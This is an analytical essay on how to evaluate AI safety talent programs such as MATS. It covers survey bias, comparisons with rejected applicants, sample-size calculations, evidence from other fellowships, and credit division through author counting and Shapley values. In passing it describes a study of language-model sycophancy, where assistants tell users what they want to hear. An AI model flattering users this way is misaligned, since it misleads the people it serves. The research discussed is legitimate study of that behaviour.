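The conflict doesn't seem to have distorted the assessment much. Sam Holton, one of its two authors, had expected almost no evidence of real changes in direction but found several clear examples. Arb also published its least flattering estimate, and anyone who identifies the same participants can check their publication histories. Still, deciding whether someone "plausibly" changed direction requires judgment, and it would have been better if someone unconnected to the camp had made those decisions without knowing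 who had attended.

### Response bias, gratitude and hindsight

The assessment also gives a rough idea of response bias. The rate among survey respondents was 16.7%, about twice Arb's preferred estimate of 7.9% from publication records. The gap could be chance, since only four answers were positive, and the two methods measure slightly different things. But Arb expected a gap in this direction because it regards surveys as biased toward very positive and very negative replies.

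About 85 alumni didn't reply to the 2024 MATS survey. The share of all alumni who had published could therefore be as low as 31%, if none of the 85 had, or as high as 85%, if all of them had. Neither extreme is likely. Readers can calculate these limits only because MATS published its response rate. Of the 17 programs Thomas-Walters audited, only two have done so.

The effect of gratitude on these answers is harder to measure. Alumni may still rely on their mentors for references and on MATS for introductions. Some hope to return, and one respondent worried that having already done MATS might reduce the chance of doing it again. Few people in that position would want to tell the organizers that the program made no difference. Arb tried to encourage honesty by promising not to share respondents' anecdotes without permission.

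There is good evidence from outside AI safety that satisfied participants can be wrong about a program's effects. NextBillion, a website about business and development, describes a farming advice program whose organizers ran a perception survey alongside a randomized trial in 2024. The farmers said the service was valuable, but the trial found that it had failed in its main aim of teaching them good agricultural practices. The parallel is imperfect, since fellows know whether a paper exists, whereas farmers may not know how much they have learned. But fellows are no better able than farmers to tell what would have happened without the program.

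Pride may lead fellows to understate the program's effect, whereas gratitude may lead them to overstate it. Some people like to think they would have succeeded on their own, and a researcher who has since done well may underrate early help. For someone who now has a senior job, pride may be at least as strong as gratitude.

Hindsight makes the path a person took seem more important than it was. Someone who met a mentor in 2022 and published with that mentor in 2023 can trace every step from the program to the paper, but does not know which collaborators they would have met elsewhere or what papers would have resulted. In the survey, MATS asked whether any "version" of an outcome would have happened, which helps, but respondents had to decide for themselves how different a paper could be and still count as a version of theirs.

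Displaced work is the easiest effect to overlook. MATS asked alumni whether the program had a negative effect on any of the outcomes they had reported. One said they would have spent more time learning to code or working on agent foundations, the theory of how rational agents reason and act. A former machine learning engineer said they might have become a better engineer by staying in their job. Another had taken time away from a PhD to do unrelated work, which slightly affected their relationship with their supervisor. But the question was unlikely to uncover papers that alumni would otherwise have written, because it covered only the outcomes they had reported.

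MATS and at least one other program are trying to improve on this evidence. Kidd told Thomas-Walters that MATS was working on an updated impact analysis, and quoted the 2024 figures in the meantime. ML4Good, which runs short AI safety bootcamps, published an impact assessment in 2026 in response to her audit. ML4Good chose its outcome measures before surveying alumni, reported a response rate and tried to account for those who didn't reply. The assessment had no comparison group, but ML4Good hopes to include one for its next cohort.

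### What a program can learn from its surveys

Answers that go against a respondent's likely bias deserve more weight. At least a fifth of the alumni who described a publication in 2024 didn't say that it depended on MATS, even "possibly". Since most of the pressures on them favored crediting the program, MATS can be fairly confident that a substantial minority of its early alumni's publications would have happened anyway. The alumnus who complained that writing a research proposal and preparing a five-minute talk took time away from research was probably sincere too.

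Surveys are also better at comparing parts of a program than at measuring the whole, because grateful respondents are likely to rate every part generously. In the 2024 survey, 82% of alumni rated their peers as the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value, compared with 72% for mentorship. MATS found that the less valuable mentors were generally those with very little time or less experience, which a program can act on without knowing how many papers it caused.

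Better questions would make the answers on papers more useful. For each one, a program could ask:

- What is the chance, in percent, that some version of this paper would exist today if you had not joined the program?
- If it would exist, how many months later would it have appeared?
- Which experiments or arguments would be missing or weaker?
- What other work did you put aside, and how likely is it that you would have published it?

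The percentages would remove the ambiguity of "possibly", and the last question would give a rough figure for displacement. Fellows would still be guessing, but a program could test how accurate such guesses are. Before making any decisions, it could ask every applicant how likely they are to publish within 18 months if rejected, then check what the rejected applicants published. If half the rejected applicants who gave themselves a 30% chance went on to publish, the program would know that its fellows' answers overstate its effect.

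## Comparing fellows with applicants who were turned away

MATS received about 2,200 applications for its summer 2026 program and made about 120 offers. The successful applicants were among the strongest in the pool, and strong applicants tend to publish more with or without a program, which evaluators call a selection effect. Suppose 60% of fellows publish within 18 months, compared with 20% of rejected applicants. Part of that 40-point gap may come from the program, but part comes from the skill, experience and motivation that got the fellows admitted. The gap measures the program's effect only if the two groups would have published at about the same rate without the program.

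### How much selection can explain

MATS has tried to predict from applications alone which fellows would publish. Its models had an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.72 to 0.78. The AUC is the chance that a model gave a higher score to a randomly chosen fellow who published than to a randomly chosen fellow who didn't.

An AUC of 0.75 can produce a large gap between admitted and rejected applicants even if a program has no effect. Suppose half of all applicants would publish anyway, and a program admits the higher-scoring half. If scores follow a normal curve among both publishers and non-publishers, 68% of the admitted group would publish, compared with 32% of the rejected group. MATS's figures are probably too high, as noted earlier, but even an AUC of 0.65 would produce a gap of about 21 points (61% against 39%).

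These estimates are unreliable. MATS fitted a separate model to each cohort, and the 95% interval for cohort 8, with only 21 people, runs from 0.56 to 0.97. The sample sizes for cohorts 6 to 8 also almost exactly match the numbers of fellows who didn't continue into the extension phase, so the models probably leave out most of the people in those cohorts who published.

Applications predict mentors' ratings of fellows less well. In MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, application data explained 8% of the variance in ratings for cohort 7, 34% for cohort 8 and 26% for cohort 9. MATS describes all three figures as below 25%, but only cohort 7's is. However, with 55 to 67 people per cohort, a model will explain some of the variance by chance. MATS's description suggests that the models used five features for cohort 7 and nine for the later cohorts. If so, the standard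 correction for chance reduces the figures to roughly zero, 23% and 12%, so it is fair to say that applications explain at most about a quarter of the variance.

Both analyses cover only people MATS admitted. They had all passed the same filters, so they differed less from one another than applicants as a whole did. A measure that helps tell good applicants from poor ones may therefore be less useful for identifying the very good ones. Scores on CodeSignal, an online coding test, predicted admission in three cohorts (AUC 0.70 to 0.78) but had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings.

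MATS concluded that precise ranking within the top fifth of applicants is "largely guesswork". This is useful for an evaluator, because if luck strongly influences who gets in near the admission line, applicants just below the line should closely resemble those just above it.

Laura Thomas-Walters makes a similar argument in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, using a senior researcher's ratings of 60 junior AI safety researchers. When the senior researcher reassessed them later, the average rating hardly changed, but individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale. The two strongest performers had initial ratings of "somewhat above average" and "below average".

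### Following near-miss applicants

The simplest design compares people on either side of the admission line. A program that wanted to do this for one round would:

1. List the applicants it waitlisted or rejected at the last stage, and the fellows it admitted in the same round. If it has enough people, it can keep only the lowest-ranked fellows.
2. Define a publication and set a date, such as 18 months after the end of the main program.
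3. Search for both groups' publications in the same way, without relying on its own alumni records.
4. Subtract the near-misses' publication rate from the fellows' rate.

The third step is easy to get wrong because successful people are easier to trace. In *Getting off to a flying start?*, Non, van Honk and colleagues (2022) could match 95% of the winners of a Dutch research grant to publication records, but only 88% of the unsuccessful applicants. A program that stays in touch with its alumni but looks up everyone else on Google Scholar would probably have a larger gap, which would make the program look more effective than it is.

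This design assumes that fellows and near-misses would have published at the same rate without the program. That is unlikely to be exactly true, since mentors had some reason to prefer the fellows. If 50% of the fellows and 45% of the near-misses would have published anyway, five percentage points of the gap would come from selection. The program can reduce this bias by comparing people with similar education and earlier publications, but it can't adjust for anything nobody recorded, such as how well someone answered a mentor's questions in an interview.

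### Regression discontinuity

A regression discontinuity uses admission scores to deal with selection. The evaluator plots applicants' publication rate against their score and fits one line to applicants below the cutoff and another to those above it. Both lines will usually slope upward, because better applicants publish more. If the program has an effect, the publication rate will also jump at the cutoff, and the size of the jump is the estimated effect. When some people above the cutoff decline their offers, or some below it get in anyway, the evaluator divides the jump in the publication rate by the jump in the attendance rate.

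The design assumes that applicants' prospects change smoothly with their scores, so that only admission changes suddenly at the cutoff. It does not require fellows and rejected applicants to be equally good on average. It does require that reviewers can't adjust scores to get a favorite admitted, and that the fitted lines have roughly the right shape. The result applies only to applicants near the cutoff.

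MATS has no single cutoff for admission, because each stream ranks its own applicants. It did use a numerical cutoff earlier in the process in summer 2026, when a composite score decided which empirical-track applicants advanced to the final stage. About 600 applicants reached that stage, but MATS found that streams almost never ranked the finalists with the lowest composite scores. Applicants just above the cutoff were therefore barely more likely to become fellows than those just below it, so comparing the two groups would reveal almost nothing about the program.

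The Dutch study had a similar problem, because the funder's 74 usable rankings, one for each discipline in each round, all had different cutoffs. Non and colleagues gave the lowest-scoring winner in each ranking a 0, the best unsuccessful applicant a −1, and so on in both directions, which let them combine all the rankings around a single cutoff. MATS could do the same with its streams, although many streams take only one or two fellows and some applicants appear in several rankings. It would also have to check that mentors didn't decide how many fellows to take after seeing who was next on the list.

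### A lottery among comparable finalists

In a lottery, mentors first choose the applicants they definitely want. For the remaining places, they list more people they would be happy to supervise than they can take. The program draws names at random from this list and follows winners and losers for the same length of time. It then compares everyone on the list who got an offer with everyone who didn't. Winners who turned the offer down still count as winners, because dropping them would make the groups less comparable.

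Since chance decides who gets an offer, the groups differ only by luck, even in traits that nobody recorded. The design assumes that the program can trace both groups equally well and that taking part in a lottery doesn't affect what people do. The second assumption could fail, because someone told they were good enough but unlucky may persist longer than someone who gets an ordinary rejection.

### How many people a study needs

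Suppose 45% of near-misses publish and a program wants to know whether it raises that to 60%. The usual standard is 80% power at 5% significance. A study that meets it will detect a real effect of this size four times out of five, and will report an effect one time in 20 if there isn't one. The number of people needed in each group is:

*n* = [1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

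*p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two publication rates and *p̄* is their average. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With rates of 0.60 and 0.45, the top of the fraction is (1.384 + 0.587)², or about 3.88. Dividing by 0.15² gives 173 people per group.

In its summer 2026 round, MATS made about 120 offers and waitlisted about 63 other applicants. Comparing groups of those sizes is about as precise as comparing two groups of 83. The table shows how many such rounds a near-miss study would need to detect effects of different sizes, assuming 45% of near-misses publish.

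| Fellows who publish | Gap | People per group | MATS rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 points | 1,565 | 19 |
| 55% | 10 points | 392 | 4.7 |
| 60% | 15 points | 173 | 2.1 |
| 65% | 20 points | 96 | 1.2 |
| 70% | 25 points | 61 | 0.7 |

One round is enough to detect a gap of about 22 points (2.8 × √(0.25 × (1/120 + 1/63)), where 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84). If the true gap were 15 points, one round would have about a 49% chance of detecting it. Two rounds would raise that chance to just under the usual standard of 80%, and three would raise it above 80%. A study would be slightly less likely to detect a gap if some of the 63 later got a place.

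With evenly spread scores and straight lines, a regression discontinuity needs about four times as many people as a simple comparison, because it has to estimate the slope of each line as well as the jump. Even if MATS had one clean cutoff and used all 600 finalists from a round, the smallest jump it could detect would be about 29 points.

A lottery needs the same 173 people per group as a simple comparison, but only applicants entered in the draw count toward the 173. Drawing 40 winners from 80 finalists would put 40 people in each group, so the study would need five rounds. At three cohorts a year, MATS's pace in 2026, five rounds would take nearly two years, plus 18 months for the last group to publish.

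A small study can also mislead people who read "no significant difference" as "the program doesn't work". If a study of one MATS round found a 10-point gap, the 95% interval would run from about −5 to 25 points, which is compatible with both no effect and a very large one. Thomas-Walters recommends pooling several programs for this reason, though readers could learn little about any one program from a pooled estimate.

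### Results from fellowships in other fields

Researchers have used these or similar methods to study several awards for early-career scientists, and have found mostly small effects on the number of papers.

Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity*, studied everyone who applied for these grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1980 and 2000. Winning a grant led to about one more publication over the next five years, a 20% increase. Regression discontinuity and ordinary regression both gave this result, which is reassuring because they deal with selection in different ways.

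The Dutch study is consistent with Jacob and Lefgren's. The Rubicon grant pays for up to two years of research abroad, and people must apply within a year of finishing a PhD. Non and colleagues compared 375 winners with 498 unsuccessful applicants who had ranked close to the line. The winners published 11.2 papers over the next five years and the others 9.5, but the winners had also published more before they applied (6.3 against 5.5). Using a regression discontinuity, they estimated the effect of the grant at 1.0 paper, with a standard error of 1.0. That isn't statistically significant, and they reported no effect. But the estimate is almost the same as Jacob and Lefgren's, and its 95% interval, from about −1 to 3 papers, is too wide to distinguish a 20% increase from no increase.

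The US National Science Foundation's graduate fellowship gives students three years of funding. The foundation also publishes a list of honorable mentions, who get no money. *Training across the academy* (Graddy-Reed, Lanahan and D'Agostino, 2021) compared 1,836 fellows with 1,842 honorable mentions of the same gender, in the same field and at similar universities. The foundation keeps its reviewers' scores private, so the study couldn't use a regression discontinuity, and some selection bias may remain. The fellowship raised the chance of completing a PhD by 2.5 percentage points. It also added 0.029 papers, about 11% of the sample average of 0.26, with each paper divided by its number of authors.

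That study found no increase in papers among the 10% who published most, which seems relevant to programs that select exceptional people. The finding is weak, however, because the ranking counts papers from the whole period, including the years after the award. Fellows were more likely than honorable mentions to be in the top 10% (12% versus 7%). If the fellowship helped some of them get there, a comparison within that group would miss the benefit.

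Stavropoulou and Viney (2026) studied 814 people who reached the last stage of applying for UK Medical Research Council awards between 2006 and 2016 (*Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*). They wanted to use the applicants' scores, but the records were incomplete, so they weighted the unsuccessful applicants to resemble the winners in age, earlier publications, previous funding and other recorded characteristics. The awards had no significant effect on the number of papers, but winners later secured more research income. Women who won also received more citations than women who didn't. There was no significant difference among men, though this doesn't by itself show that the awards affected women and men differently.

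A study of Russian grants for young medical researchers, *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists*, also found no effect on publications. Combining its results with those of similar studies from four other countries produced a small positive effect. The paper attributes this to maturation, meaning that young scientists who already publish a lot tend to publish even more as their careers develop, with or without a grant. Fellows in AI safety programs probably follow the same pattern, so comparing their output before and after a program would exaggerate its effect.

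Rejection may even help some people. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compared junior scientists who narrowly won an NIH grant, worth $1.3 million over five years on average, with those who narrowly missed one. Among those who stayed in the NIH system, the two groups published similar numbers of papers over the next ten years. But 16.1% of the near-misses' papers in the first five years were among the top 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the narrow winners' papers.

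A near miss also raised the chance of disappearing from the NIH system by about 12.6 percentage points. Wang and colleagues tested whether the near-misses looked better only because their weaker members had left. They removed enough of the least successful winners to equalize the dropout rates, and the near-misses still did better. This is fairly strong evidence against filtering alone explaining the difference, though nobody knows what the removed winners would have done if they had been rejected.

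The near-misses' lead in highly cited papers is much smaller when those who left are included. If 11% fewer near-misses remained active and those who left published nothing, the whole group would have produced 11% fewer papers but about 8% more highly cited ones (0.89 × 1.21 = 1.08). An evaluation limited to people who were still publishing would miss the shortfall in total papers.

### What carries over to a three-month program

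The awards in these studies lasted much longer than an AI safety fellowship, and their effects on the number of papers ranged from nothing detectable to about 20%. If the effect depended only on the length of funding, and a two-year grant added one paper, a three-month program would add an eighth of a paper. A very large effect on total publications is therefore unlikely. A study would need 484 people per group, or about six MATS rounds, to detect a fellowship's effect if it raised the share of people who publish by a fifth, from 45% to 54%.

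There are also reasons to expect a larger effect. Most applicants for the grants above were already researchers with supervisors and plans, whereas some MATS fellows would otherwise have gone to a technology company or taken classes. For them, a mentor and a well-chosen project could matter more than the length of the program. The effect on AI safety papers could also be much larger than the effect on all papers if rejected applicants keep publishing on other topics, so a study should count both.

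The other studies followed people for five years or more, by which time many unsuccessful applicants had found another way to do their research. Checking at 12, 18 and 36 months would show whether near-misses catch up.

### The 2026 debate

In her post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Thomas-Walters reported that none of the 17 programs she audited had published a comparison with rejected applicants. She proposed a regression discontinuity design that uses existing application scores. The main outcome would be full-time work on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision, with publication as a secondary outcome. Evaluators could find most of this data on LinkedIn and in conference proceedings without surveying anyone. She noted that applicants hadn't submitted their data for this purpose, so programs would need fresh consent or a documented legal basis for using it.

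Another commenter went further and suggested that MATS randomize admission among its best applicants for one round. Ryan Kidd of MATS gave several reasons against doing so:

- Transformative AI may be only a few years away, so every cohort matters. Slightly worse fellows could waste the time of the best mentors.
- Mentors choose the fellows, and they are unpaid volunteers. MATS can't make them supervise people they don't want, and good mentors are harder to find than good fellows.
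- The most important results, such as new organizations and influential research, typically take 6 to 18 months to appear after the program.

Thomas-Walters replied that this urgency is an argument for her design. A retrospective study randomizes nothing, doesn't ask any mentor to take a fellow they didn't choose, and makes no cohort worse. Her reply fully resolves the first two objections and most of the third, because the waiting is already over for older cohorts. MATS could look up the near-misses from summer 2024 today, but streams reviewed those applications separately, so the scores may not be comparable. MATS introduced fully centralized review only in summer 2026, and an 18-month follow-up of that cohort won't be possible until 2028.

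Kidd's objections are stronger against a lottery, but they depend on how the program runs it. If mentors draw lots only among applicants they rate equally, they can expect to lose little. MATS's conclusion about ranking applicants suggests that such ties are common, although mentors also use interviews and work tests, which may be more informative than applications. Kidd also asked what anyone would do with the results. The commenter who had suggested randomizing thought they would show which parts of a career the program affects, for example whether it gets people more jobs or better ones. A funder could use them more directly, to decide whether to pay for 20 more places.

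The same commenter, who works in global health, thought MATS should do a retrospective study but considered it fairly weak evidence, since a program could run the analysis privately and publish it only if the result was flattering. Another participant recommended publishing the outcome definitions and analysis plan before anyone sees the data, and having someone who doesn't know who was admitted decide which outcomes count. Both steps are cheap, as is a survey of the near-misses if the public record isn't enough. Paying each of the 63 people on MATS's waitlist $50, an amount suggested in the discussion, would cost $3,150.

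### The fellows far above the line

Near-miss designs measure a program's effect on the last people admitted, who may not be the people for whom it matters most. A commenter from the bootcamp ML4Good wrote that the top three participants in a group of 15 often have more impact than the other 12 combined. Nobody comparable to those three gets rejected, so comparing the 15th applicant with the 16th can't show what the program did for the top three.

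Thomas-Walters answered that exceptional applicants are also the most likely to succeed without a program, so its effect may be largest for applicants near the admission cutoff. The program may well cause a smaller share of exceptional applicants' success, but a small share of a very large achievement can still be worth more. Suppose one fellow in a cohort of 60 produces half its total value, and the other 59 divide the rest equally. If the program causes 10% of the top fellow's contribution and 50% of everyone else's, its effect on the top fellow is worth as much as its effect on about 12 of the others.

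So the two sides are partly answering different questions. A funder deciding whether a program should grow from 60 fellows to 70 needs an estimate near the line, but that estimate is much less useful for deciding whether the program should exist. The best comparison for the top fellows might be equally strong applicants who turned down an offer, but there are few of them, and many probably declined because they had something better to do. The Dutch study excluded its 59 such applicants because they were too few to analyze.

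The objection is weaker for publication rates than for overall impact. Each fellow either publishes or doesn't, so no single fellow can dominate the rate. Citations and new organizations are distributed far more unequally, so a comparison of applicants near the admission cutoff could miss most of what a program achieves on those measures.

### Rejected applicants who join other programs

Someone who narrowly misses getting into MATS may go to LASR Labs, Pivotal or the Anthropic Fellows Program, or reapply to MATS and get in. MATS found that returning applicants do better than first-time ones, mainly because more of them get through the early stages. About a fifth of the fellows in the nine-program dataset described earlier had done more than one fellowship, so many applicants who were narrowly turned away could have become fellows elsewhere or later.

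When near-misses join other effective programs, the gap that a study observes shrinks. For example, if a fellowship raises the publication rate from 45% to 60%, and 30% of near-misses join another program that works equally well, the near-misses' rate rises to 49.5% and the gap falls from 15 points to 10.5. Detecting the smaller gap would take about 350 people per group instead of 173.

Leaving out near-misses who get into other programs creates a new bias. They are probably the best of the group, so removing them makes the rest look worse and the program look better. Stavropoulou and Viney excluded 45 unsuccessful applicants who had won a similar award elsewhere. This should have favored the award, which makes their finding of no effect on publications more convincing. But it could also explain part of the higher citations among successful women, so that result deserves more caution.

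Keeping rejected applicants who joined other programs in the comparison gives a valid estimate of a narrower effect, which is the difference a place at MATS makes when other programs exist. That is the right estimate for an applicant choosing between offers or a funder considering a few more places at MATS, but not for a funder who supports most of the field. If every program were equally effective and every applicant who narrowly missed a place found one elsewhere, each program would appear to have no effect, even if together they had doubled the number of people publishing.

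A near-miss who joins another program may also displace someone else, who then displaces a third person. The effect of an extra place at MATS would then depend on who ends up without any fellowship, and that person may never have applied to MATS. Following the chain would require several programs to link their applicant records. A single program can at least ask its near-misses what they did next, and report how many joined another fellowship alongside the gap in publication rates between them and the fellows.

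## Dividing credit among fellows, mentors, programs and funders

Suppose a comparison with near-miss applicants showed that a fellowship causes 40 extra papers a year. If those papers also needed the mentors, the mentors' employers and the program's funders, each of these three groups could claim the same 40 papers. The four claims would add up to 160 papers, even though each could be true. The right way to divide the credit therefore depends on what the figures are for.

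### Three ways to count a co-authored paper

Full counting, as explained earlier, gives a program one whole paper if any author was a fellow, while fractional counting gives it *f*/*n* of a paper with *f* fellows among *n* authors. Harmonic counting gives more to authors near the front of the list. The author in position *i* gets this share:

(1/*i*) / (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*)

The second author gets half as much credit as the first, the third gets a third as much as the first, and so on. On a paper with five authors, the first gets 44% of the credit and the last gets 9%. The program then adds up its fellows' shares.

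The table applies the three methods to the four papers at the top of the research page, using the fellows MATS marks on each paper. The totals use unrounded shares.

| Paper | Fellows' positions | Full | Fractional | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | 1st of 5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Sycophancy | 2nd of 19 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Activation engineering | 2nd, 4th and 6th of 7 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
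| Emergent misalignment | 2nd of 8 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Total | | 4 | 0.81 | 1.12 |

MATS's credit falls from four papers to about one under either of the stricter methods, fractional and harmonic counting. Harmonic counting gives MATS more credit than fractional counting because all four papers have a fellow as first or second author. Weighted the same way, the four papers' 2,421 citations fall to 472 under fractional counting and 763 under harmonic counting.

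The average fractional share of 0.20 is not a reliable estimate for all of MATS's publications, because the marked fellows' average share is 0.35 on 11 works from 2026 on the same page. Multiplying 215 publications by 0.20 gives 43 papers, while multiplying by 0.35 gives 75. Determining which is closer would require the full list.

Full and fractional counting can also rank papers very differently. On its summer 2024 page, MATS lists RE-Bench, which compares AI agents with human experts on research engineering tasks, and BatchTopK, a method for training sparse autoencoders. RE-Bench has 71 citations, 23 authors and one marked fellow, and BatchTopK has 67 citations, three authors and two marked fellows. Full counting gives MATS one paper for each, while fractional counting gives it 0.04 for RE-Bench and 0.67 for BatchTopK.

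Fractional counting discourages collaboration. If a fellow and two colleagues add a fourth author who improves the paper, the program's credit drops from 0.33 to 0.25. Full counting has the opposite fault, because a program can raise its total by getting fellows added to long author lists.

Some evaluators prefer the affiliations printed on the paper to the program's own list of fellows. This gives MATS much less credit. The paper by Cunningham and colleagues lists Hoagy Cunningham under both MATS and EleutherAI, an open research group, so MATS would get half of his one-fifth share. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) lists only Ulisse Mini under MATS, although MATS marks three of its authors as fellows. The sycophancy paper lists Meg Tong as an independent researcher. Across these three papers, MATS would get 0.24 by printed affiliation,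 compared with 0.68 by its own list.

### Author order and contribution statements

Harmonic counting works only if author order reflects how much each person did. On the sparse autoencoder paper, Cunningham, Aidan Ewart and Logan Riggs share first authorship. Dividing the credit for the first three positions equally among them reduces Cunningham's share from 0.44 to 0.27.

The later ICLR version listed Robert Huben first and Cunningham second. Under harmonic counting, that reduces Cunningham's share to 0.22 and raises Huben's from 0.11 to 0.44. Huben may have done a lot of work on the revision, but an outsider can't tell whether it justified four times the credit.

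The sycophancy paper has a contribution statement, so both methods can be checked against it. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested whether AI assistants tell users what they want to hear. Mrinank Sharma led the project. Tong did most of the analysis that measured sycophancy in five assistants, and helped with the writing and other experiments. Tomasz Korbak ran initial experiments. Ethan Perez supervised, helped design all the analyses and chose the project's direction with Sharma.

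Perez is the last author, as supervisors often are in machine learning, so harmonic counting gives him 1.5% of the credit for the paper. David Duvenaud, who commented on the draft, is fourth and gets 7%. The next 14 names are in alphabetical order, so Amanda Askell, the first of them, gets 3.6 times as much credit as Miranda Zhang, the last. An evaluator could give the last author the same weight as the first, which would correct Perez's share but leave the 14 others weighted by surname.

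Fractional counting has a different problem with the same paper, because it gives 74% of the credit to the 14 authors listed alphabetically, who gave feedback or helped to develop models and infrastructure. If the credit were split equally among Sharma, Tong, Korbak and Perez, Tong's share would be 25% instead of 5%.

That division probably reflects more accurately who did the research, but it may undervalue the other authors. Several experiments used the preference model that scored possible answers during Claude 2's training. Anthropic controlled access to that model, so the experiments could not have happened without the company's help, however few hours its staff spent on them. A contribution statement describes what people did but not how hard they would have been to replace.

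### "It would not have happened without us"

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that people deciding what to do should not credit joint work by giving everyone a share of the total, although that is the natural way to do it.

In one of his cases, a hundred miners are trapped in a flooding shaft, and the weight of four people on a platform would raise the lift and save them. Four people are ready to go. A fifth could join them or save ten other people alone. The fifth person does more good by saving the ten, because the other four will save the miners anyway. But if all five go to the platform and split the credit equally, each one's share is 20 lives, so joining appears to do more good even though it saves no additional miners and leaves the ten to die.

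In another case, only four people can help, and all four are needed to save the hundred. One of them could instead save 50 people alone. That person's share of the joint rescue is 25 lives, so counting shares favors leaving, even though 50 fewer people would then be saved overall. Parfit instead compares the total result of each choice. By that standard, each of the four rescuers saves a hundred lives, with the help of the others. He did not think it was a problem that their claims add up to 400.

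The claims can also add up to zero. If five people are on the platform and four would be enough, no single person makes a difference, although together they save everyone. Parfit concluded that people sometimes have to consider what a group does, as well as what each member adds.

*Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* gives the more ordinary example of a debate that one side wins by two judges to one. The winning side and the two judges who voted for it are each responsible for the whole victory.

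If a fellowship paper needed a fellow's labor, a mentor's idea and a program's stipend, the fellow, mentor and program can each truthfully say that it wouldn't have happened without them. The 78% of MATS alumni who thought their publication "possibly" or "probably" depended on the program could say the same about their mentors. But if either of two programs would have admitted a fellow and led to the same paper, neither made a difference to whether the paper exists.

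A party's removal credit is the total output minus what the others would have produced without that party. Removal credits don't have to sum to the total, so adding several organizations' credits together produces a meaningless number.

### The Shapley value

The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, does sum to the total. Imagine the parties joining a project one at a time, and credit each with whatever its arrival adds. A party that joins early may add little because nobody else is there yet, while a party that joins last may complete the project. The Shapley value averages a party's added contribution over every possible order. For party *i* among *n* parties, the formula is:

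φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

The sum covers every group *S* that leaves out party *i*. |*S*| is the number of parties in the group, and *v*(*S*) is what the group would produce on its own.

Nuño Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, argued that the Shapley value is usually a better measure of impact than removal credit. The shares sum to the total, equivalent parties get equal shares, a party that never adds anything gets nothing, and no party can gain credit by waiting to join last.

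One of Sempere's examples has two donors, Alice and Bob, with $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a project worth 15 units of good, or each can fund a separate project worth 10. The joint project fails if either withdraws, so each donor's removal credit for it is 15. If both maximize removal credit, they choose the joint project and produce 15 units instead of 20. Their Shapley shares of the joint project are only 7.5 each, so donors who maximize Shapley shares choose the separate projects.

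Sempere also applies the method to funders. A malaria charity commits $1 million to bed nets, which persuades a foundation to add $400,000 that it would otherwise have spent half as effectively. Measured in dollars spent on nets, the charity's removal credit is $1.2 million and the foundation's is $400,000, which together exceed the $1.4 million total by $200,000. Their Shapley shares are $1.1 million and $300,000. Similarly, when a fellowship attracts outside grants for its fellows' extensions, both the program and the grantmaker deserve some credit for the resulting papers.

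The method can also divide credit when a fellow could not have produced a paper without a program, but either of two programs would have been enough. The fellow gets two thirds of the credit and each program gets a sixth, even though each program's removal credit is zero.

### A fellow, a mentor and a program

Take a project with a fellow (F), a mentor (M) and a program (P). The following invented figures give the number of papers that each group would be expected to produce by a fixed date:

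| Group | Papers |
|---|---|
| F alone | 0.1 |
| M alone | 0.4 |
| P alone | 0 |
| F and M | 0.6 |
| F and P | 0.2 |
| M and P | 0.4 |
| F, M and P | 1 |

Without the program, the fellow and mentor would have produced 0.6 papers, so the program's removal credit is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. By the same calculation, the fellow's is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 and the mentor's is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The three credits add up to 1.8, although the project produced only one paper.

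There are six orders in which the three could join, and the Shapley value is the average of each column:

| Order | F adds | M adds | P adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| F, M, P | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| F, P, M | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| M, F, P | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| M, P, F | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| P, F, M | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| P, M, F | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.15 |

The program's share is lower than its removal credit because the removal credit counts only the orders in which the program joins last.

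Only one of the seven figures in this calculation, the output of all three together, can be observed. The other six are guesses about things that didn't happen. The number of guesses grows quickly with more parties. The sycophancy paper has 19 authors, so applying the method to them would require an estimate for each of 524,287 groups. Sempere acknowledges that exact calculation becomes impractical for large groups, though approximations may be good enough.

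The shares also depend on who counts as a separate party. In one of Sempere's examples, a charity sends reminders that persuade 500,000 more people to get vaccinated at government clinics. The charity gets credit for half of them if the government counts as one party, but for only about 45,000 if it counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary. The same thing happens in the fellowship example if we split P into a program and its funder, neither of which can do anything without the other. Although the project is unchanged, their combined share rises from 0.15 to 0.22, while the mentor's falls from 0.55 to 0.53 and the fellow's from 0.30 to 0.26.

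### When a fair share is a bad guide

Critics of Sempere's argument reply that a fair way to divide credit can still lead to bad decisions. Suppose Alice has already paid her $1,000 into the joint project. Bob can now complete it and create 15 units, or fund his own project and create 10. If he compares his 7.5-unit share of the joint project with the 10 units from his own, he will make the mistake Parfit identified and choose his own project, leaving the world worse off.

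Defenders of the Shapley value answer that this calculation is wrong because Alice's payment is already settled. If her payment is taken as given, Bob is the only party left, and his Shapley value is the full 15. Parfit's second rescue has a similar solution. If the calculation includes the 50 lives that one rescuer could save alone, that rescuer's Shapley value is 62.5 for joining and 50 for leaving, so joining is the right choice.

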